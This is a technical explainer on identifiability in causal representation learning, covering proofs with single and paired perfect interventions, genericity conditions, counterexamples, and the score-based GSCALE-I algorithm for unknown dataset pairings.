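The proof still holds if the ratio is flat only at isolated points. For example, if an intervention widens a standard normal distribution to variance 4, the ratio is flat only at zero. The proof then gives ∂ψ₁/∂ẑ₂ = 0 at all other points, and since this derivative is continuous, it is zero at the remaining points too.

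Identification can fail when the exceptions fill a whole interval. Suppose two independent variables have densities that are constant between −1 and 1 and fall away smoothly outside. Each intervention substitutes another density that is also constant on that interval, possibly at a different height. All three joint densities (undisturbed, first variable changed, second variable changed) are then constant on a square. Suppose a map rotates each point in a disc inside this square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and fades smoothly to zero at the rim. The map preserves area and moves points only where the densities are constant, so it leaves all three distributions unchanged. It mixes the two variables inside the disc, and no amount of data can reveal the mixing. The densities don't have to be flat. If the ratio of intervened to undisturbed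 density is constant on an interval for each variable, rescaling the variables can make their densities flat there.

This counterexample, which follows the one in *Causal Component Analysis*, shows that the theorem is false without some condition of this kind. Some violations still allow identification. If only the second variable had a flat ratio, the first dataset would still isolate the first variable, and the perfect intervention would then isolate the second. Identification can fail when interventions leave the relative frequencies unchanged over part of the range of several variables at once, for example when they affect only extreme values.

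### Two variables with unknown targets

An analyst who knows nothing about the targets cannot succeed, because every dataset might target the same variable. If the analyst knows that each dataset targets a different variable, but not which one, the difficulty depends on the graph. Not knowing hardly matters when the graph has no arrows, because the analyst can name the variables after the datasets. But if there is an arrow, an analyst who is wrong about the targets can mistake the effect for the cause.

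For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the variables and the graph can still be recovered up to permutation and reparametrisation. Their theorem requires a dataset known to be free of interventions, one perfect intervention on each variable, faithfulness, and continuously differentiable densities that are positive everywhere. It also requires interventional discrepancy at every point, not just almost everywhere, and one further condition.

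In both models, we number the variables so that the cause comes first if there is an arrow. Dataset A comes from the intervention on the arm, and dataset B from the intervention on the light. A candidate model can assign these datasets to its own variables in two ways.

In the aligned case, the candidate assigns A to Ẑ₁ and B to Ẑ₂. The proof for known targets applies unchanged, whether or not the candidate has an arrow, so each estimated variable is a rescaling of the true one. Rescaling two variables separately cannot make dependent variables independent or independent variables dependent. By faithfulness, the candidate therefore has an arrow exactly when the true graph does.

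In the misaligned case, the candidate model matches B to Ẑ₁ and A to Ẑ₂. If the true graph has no arrow, the same steps show that the candidate differs only in that the variables' names are swapped. If only the true graph has an arrow, the steps show that each true variable is a function of one of the candidate's independent variables, which is impossible because the arm and the light are dependent.

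That leaves a candidate that also has an arrow but treats the light's dataset as an intervention on the cause. Dividing the density in B by the undisturbed density now gives

R = p̃₂(z₂) / p₂(z₂ | z₁) = q̃₁(ẑ₁) / q₁(ẑ₁)

Differentiating no longer helps, because the true side of the equation involves both variables. But the equation still shows that R is a function of Ẑ₁ alone. In the candidate, dataset A changes only the mechanism of Ẑ₂, the effect, so Ẑ₁ must have the same distribution in A as in the undisturbed data, and therefore so must R.

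The theorem's further condition, called genericity, rules this out. It requires some continuous function F for which

E₀[F(R)] ≠ E_A[F(R)]

where E₀ is the average over undisturbed data and E_A the average over dataset A. In other words, moving the arm must change the distribution of R. (The published proof reaches the same contradiction by a longer route, computing the density of R in two ways.) Linear functions F are no use here, since the average of R is 1 in both datasets.

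von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that mechanisms chosen without regard to one another should satisfy the condition, and that a violation requires fine-tuning. They compare it to the pathological exceptions that theorems on telling cause from effect in observed data also have to exclude. If there is no arrow the condition can never hold, because R then depends only on the light, whose distribution doesn't change when the arm moves. This is harmless, since the proof doesn't use genericity in that case.

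An analyst can check genericity from the observations, even though it is a condition on hidden mechanisms. R is also the ratio of the density of X in dataset B to its undisturbed density, which a classifier can estimate. The corresponding ratio for dataset A depends only on the arm, so it has the same distribution in B as in the undisturbed data. An analyst who doesn't know which dataset is which can compute both ratios and check whether the distribution of each differs between the undisturbed data and the other intervention's dataset. The ratio whose distribution differs comes from the intervention on the effect. If neither differs, either there is no arrow or genericity fails.

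### Two worked examples

Let the arm's position Z₁ be standard normal and let Z₂ = 0.5Z₁ + U₂, with U₂ standard normal. One intervention draws the arm from N(1, 1), a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other draws the light from N(0, 1). Then

R = exp(−z₁z₂/2 + z₁²/8)

Try F(y) = y². For a fixed arm position, averaging R² over the light's undisturbed mechanism gives

∫ p̃₂(z₂)² / p₂(z₂ | z₁) dz₂ = exp(z₁²/4)

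The last step is to average over the arm, Z₁. The mean of exp(Z₁²/4) is √2 ≈ 1.41 if Z₁ is standard normal, and √2 · e^(1/2) ≈ 2.33 if Z₁ comes from N(1, 1). These means differ, so genericity holds. By contrast, the squared ratio for the arm's own dataset averages e ≈ 2.72 in both the undisturbed data and the light's dataset, as expected for a cause.

Now replace the intervention on the arm with one whose density is

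p̃₁(z₁) = p₁(z₁) · (1 + tanh z₁)

This is a valid density, because tanh is odd and its contribution integrates to zero. The intervention makes each positive position more likely and the matching negative position less likely by the same amount, so the distribution of the arm's distance from zero doesn't change. The ratio p̃₁/p₁ increases everywhere, so discrepancy holds for the arm.

However, genericity fails completely. For a fixed arm position, log R is normal with mean −z₁²/8 and variance z₁²/4. Both depend only on the arm's distance from zero, which the intervention doesn't affect. R therefore has the same distribution in both datasets, and no function F can distinguish the two.

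Genericity is a sufficient condition, so a false solution need not exist when it fails, and none exists in this example. In a misaligned candidate, log R would have to be a function of Ẑ₁. The gradient of log R vanishes at the origin, so the derivative of that function would have to vanish at the corresponding value of Ẑ₁. The gradient would then vanish along the whole curve of points with that value of Ẑ₁, but it vanishes only at the origin.

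A small change to the light's mechanism does produce a false solution. Keep both interventions, but let

Z₂ = −√(1 + Z₁²) + U₂

so that the light responds to the arm's distance from zero but not to its side. With s = √(1 + z₁²), the log-ratio is log R = s·z₂ + s²/2. It increases with z₂ everywhere, so discrepancy holds at every point for both variables, but by the same symmetry R still has the same distribution in the undisturbed data and in dataset A.

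In the false solution, Ẑ₁ = log R. The density of dataset B is the undisturbed density multiplied by R, which depends only on Ẑ₁, so B looks like an intervention on Ẑ₁. Ẑ₂ comes from the Darmois construction, which takes the cumulative probability of Z₁ given Ẑ₁ in dataset A and stretches it from the unit interval to the whole line. This makes Ẑ₂ independent of Ẑ₁ in dataset A. Since Ẑ₁ has the same distribution there as in the undisturbed data, A looks like a perfect intervention on Ẑ₂. The false solution therefore fits all three datasets, even though Ẑ₁ mixes arm and light and both intervention targets are wrong.

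So the theorem needs a condition of this kind. The violation also seems more plausible than the term "fine-tuning" suggests. It arises when the light does not depend on one aspect of the arm's position and the intervention on the arm changes only that aspect, which could well happen in a symmetric machine.

### Does discrepancy have to hold everywhere?

In the first worked example, the derivative of log R with respect to z₂ is −z₁/2, which is zero along the line z₁ = 0. The same happens with any linear mechanism and normal noise. If the light has mean bz₁ and variance σ², and the intervention draws it from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², the derivative is

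(z₂ − bz₁)/σ² − (z₂ − m)/τ²

If b is not zero, this is always zero along some line. Read literally, the two-variable theorem therefore excludes every linear Gaussian model with an arrow between the variables, including the simulated ones on which von Kügelgen and colleagues tested it.

The published proof uses the stronger condition to invert R as a function of z₂ for each arm position. In the example, R equals 1 for every z₂ when z₁ = 0, so it has no inverse there. But the argument above from the distribution of R uses neither an inverse nor a derivative. The other cases use derivatives, but the continuity argument from the known-target theorem allows exceptions on a set of zero volume. The conclusion therefore holds with discrepancy almost everywhere, and the first worked example is identifiable. This agrees with the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues, which covers linear Gaussian latent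 models with any number of variables.

### Three or more variables

von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is enough for any number of variables, given suitable genericity conditions. They see the main obstacle as combinatorial, because there are n! − 1 ways of assigning the datasets to the wrong variables. That is 5 ways with three variables and 3,628,799 with ten. *Causal Component Analysis* also lists the question as open for graphs with arrows, and there appears to be no published proof or refutation as of December 2026.

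Later results only partly answer this question. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, but it recovers only the graph, not the variables themselves. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recovers the whole graph for any number of variables, even from soft interventions with unknown targets. However, it restricts the latent mechanisms, for instance to a nonlinear function of the parents plus normal noise, and requires many more datasets. For a chain of three variables, one of its conditions alone requires nine environments, compared with four for undisturbed data plus one intervention per variable.

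But the combinatorial obstacle looks avoidable. The following argument combines ideas from the two papers that pose the question, though it appears in neither. We name each true variable after the dataset that targets it, and each estimated variable after the dataset that the candidate assigns to it. Let rₖ be the ratio of the density in dataset k to the undisturbed density. It is the same function of X in both models, and in each model it depends only on variable k and that variable's parents. An intervention on another variable j can therefore change the distribution of rₖ only if j is an ancestor of k.

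Now assume a genericity condition for each arrow j → k in the true graph: rₖ has a different distribution in dataset j than in the undisturbed data. Then j must also be an ancestor of k in every candidate that fits, so any causal order of the candidate's graph is also a causal order of the true graph. The known-target theorem needs only a shared order, so with discrepancy it shows that each estimated variable is a rescaling of the true one. Faithfulness then implies that the two graphs have the same arrows. If this argument is right, the conjecture holds with one genericity condition per arrow, and we can prove it without checking the n! − 1 wrong assignments. With two variables, the condition is the same as the one in the published theorem.

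All of this depends on the undisturbed dataset. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) shows that without it, one perfect intervention on each of two variables is not enough, even when the mixing is linear. For example, if the variables are normal with mean zero, there is always a single linear map that makes them uncorrelated, and hence independent, in both interventional datasets. An edgeless graph with one intervention on each variable then fits both datasets, even if the true graph has an arrow.

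## Why do two perfect interventions per variable suffice for any number of variables?

The proofs in the previous section divide the density of an interventional dataset by the undisturbed density. If the target has parents, the quotient still depends on them, which causes most of the difficulties. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the densities of two interventional datasets with the same target. Their theorem holds for any number of latent variables, whatever the form of the mechanisms and the mixing function.

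### The theorem

The assumptions are as follows.

- The analyst knows the number n of latent variables.
- The mixing function g is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse. All datasets share g, the graph and every mechanism that no intervention has replaced.
- All densities are continuously differentiable and positive everywhere.
- The latent distribution is faithful to the graph.
- The datasets come in coupled pairs. Both datasets in a pair come from perfect interventions on the same single variable, and every variable is the target of at least one pair. The analyst knows which datasets form a pair, but not which variable the pair targets.
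- The two interventions in a pair differ. If they draw Zᵢ from the densities p̃ᵢ and p̄ᵢ, the ratio p̃ᵢ/p̄ᵢ has a nonzero derivative at every value of Zᵢ.

If a candidate model satisfies the same assumptions and reproduces every dataset, its variables and graph match the true ones up to permutation and reparametrisation.

The last assumption is interventional discrepancy between the two interventions on each variable, rather than between one intervention and the undisturbed mechanism. With two interventions per variable, ten latent variables require at least twenty datasets, compared with eleven for one intervention per variable plus undisturbed data.

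### Recovering the variables

As before, let ψ be the map from a candidate's estimated values back to the true ones, so Z = ψ(Ẑ). Take a pair that targets Zᵢ, and let Ẑₖ be the variable that the candidate treats as the target. Dividing the density of one dataset by that of the other cancels the determinant from the change-of-variables formula, as in the earlier proofs, and every mechanism except the target's. Even the mechanisms of Zᵢ's children cancel, because the children take new values but still respond to Zᵢ by the same rule. What remains is

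q̃ₖ(ẑₖ) / q̄ₖ(ẑₖ) = p̃ᵢ(zᵢ) / p̄ᵢ(zᵢ), with zᵢ = ψᵢ(ẑ)

The left side depends only on ẑₖ. Differentiating with respect to any other coordinate ẑₗ gives

0 = (p̃ᵢ/p̄ᵢ)′(zᵢ) · ∂ψᵢ/∂ẑₗ

The first factor is never zero, so the second must be zero. Zᵢ is therefore a function of Ẑₖ alone. The proof for known targets used the same calculation, but it had to start with a variable without parents and work through the rest in causal order. Here neither side of the equation contains any parents, so the calculation works for each variable separately.

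If there are more than n pairs, some of them share a target, and the analyst may not know which. Suppose a candidate assigns two pairs to different variables, Ẑₖ and Ẑₘ, when both target the same true variable Zᵢ. Then Zᵢ would be a function of Ẑₖ alone and also of Ẑₘ alone, so it would have to be constant, which contradicts the invertibility of ψ. So if a candidate assigns n pairs to its n variables, one to each, those pairs also target n different true variables.

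A more direct argument uses the ratio p̃ᵢ/p̄ᵢ, which equals the ratio of the two densities of X, so we can estimate it from data. Its derivative is never zero, so it either always increases or always decreases with zᵢ, and its logarithm is therefore Zᵢ up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling. In principle, one could train a classifier on each pair of datasets to tell the two apart, and the log-odds of the n classifiers would give the n latent variables up to such rescalings.

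### Two examples with normal distributions

Suppose one intervention draws the arm's position from N(0, 1) and the other draws it from N(1, 1). The second density divided by the first is

exp(−(z − 1)²/2 + z²/2) = exp(z − 1/2)

The slope is also exp(z − 1/2), which is never zero. If the datasets are equally large, the log-odds of an ideal classifier are z − 1/2, which is the arm's position minus 1/2.

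Now let the second intervention draw from N(0, 4), where 4 is the variance. The ratio becomes ½ · exp(3z²/8). Its slope, (3z/8) · exp(3z²/8), is zero at z = 0, so the strict condition excludes this pair. Among normal distributions, the condition allows only pairs with equal variances and different means, because if the variances differ, the slope of the log-ratio is a linear function of z that crosses zero.

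*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) requires the slope to be nonzero only almost everywhere, which is true for any two different normal distributions. The proof still works, by the same continuity argument as with known targets.

However, the shortcut with classifiers no longer works, because the ratio for N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) depends only on z². A classifier can therefore learn the arm's distance from the centre but not which side it is on. But images with the arm on the left and those with it on the right form two regions that meet where the arm is at the centre, and a smooth, invertible encoder must give the two regions opposite signs. Which side is positive remains arbitrary, as the definition of identification allows.

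### Recovering the arrows

Once each estimated variable is a rescaling of a true one, the graphs can differ only in their arrows. Suppose the true graph has an arrow Zᵢ → Zⱼ that the candidate graph lacks, and consider a dataset with a perfect intervention on Zᵢ. In the candidate graph, the intervention removes every arrow into its version of Zᵢ, so this variable can influence the candidate's version of Zⱼ only through that version's parents. The two variables are therefore independent given those parents. Rescaling each variable separately preserves conditional independence, so Zᵢ and Zⱼ must also be independent given the corresponding true variables. Faithfulness rules this out because the true graph has an arrow between them.

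The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the candidate has no extra arrows. This direction requires the candidate to be faithful, because an unfaithful candidate could have extra arrows that don't affect the distribution and still fit.

In the running example, where Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ with noise variance 1, the arm and light have a correlation of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 in the dataset where the arm is drawn from N(0, 1). Their correlation is zero in both datasets that come from interventions on the light. The arrow must therefore go from the arm to the light.

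The published proof applies faithfulness to the distribution after an intervention, but the paper assumes it only for the undisturbed distribution. Faithfulness in the undisturbed distribution doesn't guarantee faithfulness after an intervention. Suppose Z₁ is a fair coin that influences a second coin, Z₂, and Z₃ records, with occasional errors, whether the two agree. In undisturbed data, Z₃ will usually depend on Z₂. But if an intervention sets Z₂ independently of Z₁, the coins agree half the time whatever Z₂ is, so Z₃ is independent of Z₂ even though Z₂ is one of its direct causes. The same can happen with smooth densities. It is safest to assume faithfulness in the interventional distributions as well.

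### What the second intervention replaces

The theorem doesn't require an undisturbed dataset, because every undisturbed mechanism already appears in the datasets that target other variables. In the example of the arm and the light, the datasets that target the light contain the arm's ordinary distribution p₁(z₁), and those that target the arm contain the light's ordinary response p₂(z₂ | z₁). The product of the two is the undisturbed density. Varıcı and colleagues also recover the variables from coupled interventional data alone, and in their method undisturbed data help only with the graph.

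A second intervention on the light rules out the model without arrows from the end of the previous section, in which a single linear map made two normal variables independent in both datasets. Suppose the arm has variance 1 in the light's datasets, and the light has variance w in one and w′ in the other. Two linear combinations a₁Z₁ + a₂Z₂ and b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂ are uncorrelated in both datasets only if

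a₁b₁ + w · a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁ + w′ · a₂b₂ = 0

Since w and w′ differ, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are both zero, so each combination is a multiple of one original variable. But those variables are correlated in the arm's datasets, so a model without arrows does not fit.

The second intervention also removes the need for genericity. That condition excluded false models that treat the light's dataset as an intervention on a blend of arm and light. In the earlier counterexample, the blend was

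Ẑ₁ = s · z₂ + s²/2, with s = √(1 + z₁²)

A second perfect intervention on the light, with density p̄₂, produces a dataset that the false model doesn't fit. The analyst knows that the datasets from the two interventions form a pair, so the false model has to treat both as interventions on Ẑ₁. The ratio p̃₂(z₂)/p̄₂(z₂) would then have to depend on Ẑ₁ alone. This ratio determines z₂, so Ẑ₁ would have to determine z₂ too. But Ẑ₁ doesn't determine z₂, because it equals 1/2 both at z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 and at z₁ = 1, z₂ ≈ −0.35.

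With n variables, the same reasoning handles each pair separately, so the proof avoids the combinatorial problem of wrongly assigned targets.

### Could an experimenter obtain such pairs?

von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that an analyst could know the pairs if both datasets come from the same experimental setup with different parameters. For example, somebody might run the same unlabelled motor at two settings without knowing which part of the machine it moves.

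Knowing which datasets share a target is more knowledge than the phrase "unknown targets" suggests. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, it is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a relabelling of the variables. The analyst can call the first group's target "variable 1", the second group's "variable 2", and so on, but still doesn't know how these variables affect one another. Ng and colleagues think even the grouping is often unavailable in biology and robotics.

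Two experiments can also seem to share a target when they do not. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a simplified example in which total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and a heart disease score has mean 2 · LDL − HDL. Raising LDL by 1 on average raises the expected score by 2, while raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. Both actions change the distribution of total cholesterol in exactly the same way, so an experimenter might record them as interventions on total cholesterol. But the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease differs between the two datasets, so it doesn't cancel in the ratio, and the proof fails at its first step.

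One can intervene on a variable without having identified it, just as one can turn a knob without knowing what it controls, although this "might seem strange at first glance" (*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). It is harder to be sure that the intervention is perfect, because it has to override every influence on the target, including unknown ones. Varıcı and colleagues give the example of setting one joint of a robot arm at random. If the joint's possible angles depend on the positions of the other joints, the intervention is soft. Ng and colleagues note that soft interventions are also common in genomics, for instance with RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity.

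Completely disabling a gene comes closer to cutting all influences on it, but it fixes the gene's activity at one value. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires each intervention to draw the activity from a distribution with positive density everywhere. Disabling the same gene twice also wouldn't give the two different distributions the theorem requires.

Uniform randomisation also causes problems. Suppose one experiment places the arm uniformly between −2 and 2, and the other between −1 and 1. The ratio of the second density to the first is 2 in the inner range and 0 outside it, so it shows only whether the arm is near the centre. The theorem applies most clearly to a device that completely overrides one component with random values and has two settings in which those values have different averages.

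### If the image does not determine the latent state

If g isn't invertible, the map ψ doesn't exist. The density of an image is then a sum over all the latent states that produce it, and the other mechanisms no longer cancel. Objects in an image are a common example. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) notes that their lack of a natural order makes the process that generates the image non-invertible.

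Take two identical balls with independent positions Z₁ and Z₂, and let Z₂ be standard normal. The interventions on the first ball draw its position from N(0, 1) and N(1, 1). An image with balls at a and b could come from the state (a, b) or from (b, a), so the ratio of the two densities is

(exp(a − 1/2) + exp(b − 1/2)) / 2

This depends on both positions, so the pair no longer isolates one variable.

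Additional measurements can help. If the arm sometimes hides the light from one camera, a second camera recording the same scene may still see it, and the two images together may determine the latent state. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) proves identification results for several such measurements, each of which may capture only some of the latent variables. But no number of cameras can distinguish two identical balls. Sensor noise also creates ambiguity because slightly different latent states can then produce the same image.

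Invertibility can also conflict with the assumption that the noise terms are independent. If two latent variables share a hidden cause, adding that cause to the model can restore independence. But von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this can make the latent system very large, and an image is less likely to determine every variable in a large system.

### If some latent states never occur

The assumption that every density is positive everywhere is mainly a convenience. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, the density only needs to be positive on a product of intervals, so that each variable has its own range and every combination of values within those ranges is possible. Regions of other shapes can cause problems, especially if the ratio of the two interventional densities is not strictly increasing or decreasing.

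Suppose the arm and the light are independent, and the light's brightness varies continuously within a dim band and a bright band but never falls between them. The interventions on the arm draw its position from N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), and its distribution without intervention is also symmetric around zero. An encoder could then give the arm's position correctly when the light is bright but reverse its sign when the light is dim. This encoder is smooth and invertible on all the states that occur. It also fits every dataset, because reversing the sign of a symmetric variable doesn't change its distribution. Within each band it recovers the arm, but over the whole dataset its output depends on both the arm's position and the light's brightness.

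The same gap between local and global recovery arises in other methods for separating latent variables. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) assumes that any two possible latent states are joined by a path of possible states. Without this assumption, the matching between true and estimated variables could differ between disconnected regions.

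*Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) points out that a connected set of states is not enough in general. Suppose the possible values of (Ẑ₁, Ẑ₂) form a letter C, two horizontal bars joined at the left. A function of both variables can have zero derivative with respect to Ẑ₂ everywhere and still take different values on the upper and lower bars, because no vertical line inside the C connects their right-hand ends. *Mechanistic Independence* proves that local recovery extends to the whole space if the space is connected and has no holes, and if the states that share any given value of one factor are also connected. A product of intervals meets both conditions, but the C fails the second.

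A pair of interventions with different means avoids these problems. If the distributions for the arm are N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the log-ratio gives the arm's position in every state, whatever the shape of the set of possible states. The encoder that reverses the sign would fail because its output in the second dataset would average 1 when the light is bright and −1 when it is dim.

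## Must we know which datasets share an intervention target?

The density-ratio proof works only if the analyst knows which two datasets share an intervention target. Varıcı and colleagues show that the analyst can work out the pairing from the data if there is also a dataset collected without intervention. Their proof uses score functions, the gradients of log densities, and also gives an algorithm for finding the encoder.

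### Which parts of the score change

Extend the running example with a second light that responds to the first. The arm Z₁ affects the first light Z₂, which affects the second light Z₃, so the graph is the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and

log p(z) = log p₁(z₁) + log p₂(z₂ | z₁) + log p₃(z₃ | z₂)

A perfect intervention on the first light replaces the middle term with log p̃₂(z₂). Subtracting the undisturbed score from the new one cancels the other terms and leaves the gradient of log p̃₂(z₂) − log p₂(z₂ | z₁). The gradient's third coordinate is zero because z₃ doesn't appear. The first coordinate is −∂ log p₂(z₂ | z₁)/∂z₁, which must be nonzero for some values, because otherwise the light would not respond to the arm and there would be no arrow. The second coordinate must also be nonzero somewhere, because otherwise the old and new mechanisms would be the same.

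The same calculation for each target gives this table of changes relative to undisturbed data:

| Score coordinate | Target Z₁ | Target Z₂ | Target Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | nonzero | nonzero | 0 |
| Z₂ | 0 | nonzero | nonzero |
| Z₃ | 0 | 0 | nonzero |

The nonzero entries in each column are the target and its parents, so the table contains the whole graph.

Now compare two perfect interventions on the same variable. The difference between the two log densities is log p̄₂(z₂) − log p̃₂(z₂), which involves only z₂. For example, let Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ with standard normal noise, and suppose that one intervention draws the light from N(0, 1) and the other from N(1, 1). Then the changes in the score are

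undisturbed to N(0, 1): (4z₁ − 2z₂, −2z₁, 0)
N(0, 1) to N(1, 1): (0, 1, 0)

A table that compares the two interventions on each of the three variables therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal.

### From observed scores to latent scores

The analyst can estimate the scores of the images but not those of the hidden variables. A candidate encoder h connects the two through its decoder h⁻¹, which turns estimated latent values ẑ back into an image x. Let J(ẑ) be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and let V(ẑ) be the factor by which the decoder stretches volume near ẑ. In every dataset, the log density of Ẑ is the log density of X plus log V(ẑ). By the chain rule,

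score of Ẑ = J(ẑ)ᵀ · (score of X) + ∇ log V(ẑ)

The last term depends only on the decoder, so it is the same in every dataset and cancels when we subtract two scores:

difference between scores of Ẑ = J(ẑ)ᵀ · (difference between scores of X)

Each coordinate of the result is the rate at which the log-ratio of the two datasets' densities changes as one latent coordinate changes the decoded image, with the other latent coordinates held fixed.

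With this formula, the analyst needs to estimate the score differences of X only once, for example by training a classifier to tell two datasets apart and differentiating its log-odds. To evaluate another encoder, the analyst multiplies these differences by a different Jacobian.

### GSCALE-I

Varıcı and colleagues call their algorithm GSCALE-I (Generalized Score-based Causal Latent Estimation via Interventions). When the pairs are known, it builds a table for each candidate encoder, with one row per latent coordinate and one column per pair of datasets. Each entry is the average absolute difference between the pair's two latent scores in that coordinate. The algorithm chooses an encoder whose table has the fewest nonzero entries.

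With n variables, the minimum number of nonzero entries in the table is n. An invertible change of variables cannot turn a nonzero gradient into zero, so every column has at least one nonzero entry, and the true encoder gives exactly one per column. In the numerical example, the log-ratio for the first light's pair is z₂ − 1/2. If an encoder instead returns Z₁, Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₃, this log-ratio becomes ẑ₂ − ẑ₁ − 1/2 in the encoder's coordinates. It now varies with two coordinates, so the table has four nonzero entries instead of three.

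If an encoder reaches the minimum, the log-ratio for each pair varies with only one estimated variable. The pair's target is then a function of that variable alone, as in the density-ratio proof. The score difference is the gradient of this log-ratio, so the two proofs use the same fact when the pairs are known.

The algorithm finds the arrows in the causal graph by comparing the scores without any intervention to the scores under one intervention on each variable. If intervening on one variable changes the score in another variable's coordinate, that other variable is a parent of the one intervened on.

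The theorem assumes an exact solution to this search over all invertible encoders. In practice, one has to choose a family of functions, such as neural networks, and replace the count of nonzero entries with something differentiable. In their simulations, Varıcı and colleagues minimise the sum of the entries. An encoder could shrink that sum just by multiplying its outputs by a large constant, so they add penalties for large outputs and for failing to reconstruct X.

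### When the pairing is unknown

Environments are uncoupled when the analyst has two complete rounds of experiments, each with one dataset for every variable, but doesn't know which dataset in the second round has the same intervention target as a given dataset in the first.

By the theorem, an undisturbed dataset and two such rounds of perfect interventions are enough to identify the variables and the graph up to permutation and reparametrisation. The mixing function and the densities must meet the same conditions as before, but the theorem doesn't require faithfulness.

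The uncoupled theorem requires more interventional discrepancy than the version with known pairs. The condition must hold between the two interventions on a variable and also between each of them and the undisturbed mechanism. With known pairs, one of the two interventions on the arm could draw its position from the usual distribution, making that dataset just another undisturbed sample, but the uncoupled theorem excludes this case.

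GSCALE-I handles the unknown pairing by trying every possibility. For each proposed pairing, it looks for an encoder that meets these conditions:

- The two datasets in each proposed pair differ in only one score coordinate, and each pair has its own coordinate.
- The first round of interventions gives the same graph as the second.
- Every intervention changes the score in its own target's coordinate, and no two variables are parents of each other.

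Sparsity alone would not be enough. Suppose the arm and the first light are independent standard normal variables, with no arrow between them. The first round draws the arm from N(1, 1) in one dataset and the light from N(1, 1) in the other. The second round draws the arm from N(−2, 1) and the light from N(2, 1). An analyst mistakenly pairs the arm's first dataset with the light's second, and the light's first with the arm's second. The log-ratios for these wrong pairs are

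(z₁ − 1/2) − (2z₂ − 2) = z₁ − 2z₂ + 3/2
(z₂ − 1/2) − (−2z₁ − 2) = 2z₁ + z₂ + 3/2

With an encoder that returns Ẑ₁ = Z₁ − 2Z₂ and Ẑ₂ = 2Z₁ + Z₂, each log-ratio varies with one coordinate, so the table is as sparse as it would be for the true encoder. Ẑ₁ and Ẑ₂ are also independent in all four interventional datasets. The mean of Ẑ₂ is 2 in both datasets that supposedly target Ẑ₁, and the mean of Ẑ₁ is −2 in the other two. A model without arrows therefore fits all four datasets with perfect interventions, although both of its variables mix arm and light.

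Comparison with the undisturbed data reveals the mistake. Solving for the arm gives z₁ = (ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂)/5. The density of each of the arm's two datasets differs from the undisturbed density by a factor that depends only on z₁, so each intervention changes the score in both coordinates. The false model treats one of these datasets as an intervention on Ẑ₁ and the other as an intervention on Ẑ₂. To explain the score changes, Ẑ₂ would have to be a parent of Ẑ₁ and Ẑ₁ a parent of Ẑ₂, which is impossible in an acyclic graph.

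In the general proof, every wrong pairing leads to the same contradiction. If some datasets are wrongly paired, there is a variable Zₐ whose two datasets are in different pairs but whose ancestors' datasets are all correctly paired. The candidate treats Zₐ's two datasets as interventions on two different estimated variables, Ẑ_b and Ẑ_c. Because the datasets of Zₐ's parents are correctly paired, each parent depends on only one estimated variable, which is neither Ẑ_b nor Ẑ_c. Any change in coordinate b or c of the score in either of Zₐ's datasets must therefore come through Zₐ itself.

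Each intervention has to change its own target's coordinate, so Zₐ must vary with both Ẑ_b and Ẑ_c. Both datasets then change both coordinates. One implies that Ẑ_c is a parent of Ẑ_b, and the other implies the reverse. The two rounds must give the same graph, so that graph would need both arrows. No encoder can meet the conditions, so the algorithm rejects the pairing. Under the correct pairing, the true encoder meets them, and the theorem for known pairs then applies to any sparsest solution.

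This proof requires only that each variable be the target of exactly two datasets. It doesn't use the division into two rounds, so the result appears to hold even for a single unsorted collection. Without the division, however, the number of possible pairings for ten variables would rise from 3,628,800 to 654,729,075.

Even the smaller number makes exhaustive search impractical, since each pairing requires its own search over nonlinear encoders. With finite data, no encoder will meet the conditions exactly, so the analyst also has to decide which of many approximate fits is good enough. The simulations in the conference paper, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, use only known pairs and so don't test this step.

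### What the undisturbed data add

When the pairs are known, the analyst needs undisturbed data only to learn the graph, but when they are unknown, that data can also be necessary for recovering the variables, as the example of the arm and the light shows. That example depends on a coincidence in the sizes of the four shifts. If the second light intervention had used N(3, 1) instead of N(2, 1), the two log-ratios would have given correlated variables, and the false model would not have fitted. With the undisturbed dataset, the analyst doesn't have to assume that such coincidences don't occur.

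As with known pairs, the second round of interventions makes the genericity condition unnecessary, even though the analyst doesn't know which datasets from the two rounds share a target.

Undisturbed data are also what make faithfulness unnecessary. von Kügelgen and colleagues recover arrows from conditional independences, and an exact cancellation can hide an arrow from such a test. Take the earlier example of Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ and Z₃ = 3Z₂ − 6Z₁ + U₃, in which Z₁ and Z₃ are independent despite the arrow between them. If the noise in Z₃ is standard normal, a perfect intervention on Z₃ changes the first coordinate of the score by

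6(z₃ − 3z₂ + 6z₁)

This is nonzero almost everywhere, so the arrow is detectable. The score comparison uses the mechanism of Z₃ directly, so the effect of Z₁ through Z₂ cannot cancel the direct effect. The comparison requires only that, for every arrow, the child's mechanism varies with the parent when the other parents stay fixed.

The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues also requires every candidate model to be faithful to its own graph. In the longer paper, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı and colleagues call this "a strong requirement to verify" and an obstacle to designing algorithms. GSCALE-I avoids this requirement because it derives the graph from the scores instead of proposing and testing one.

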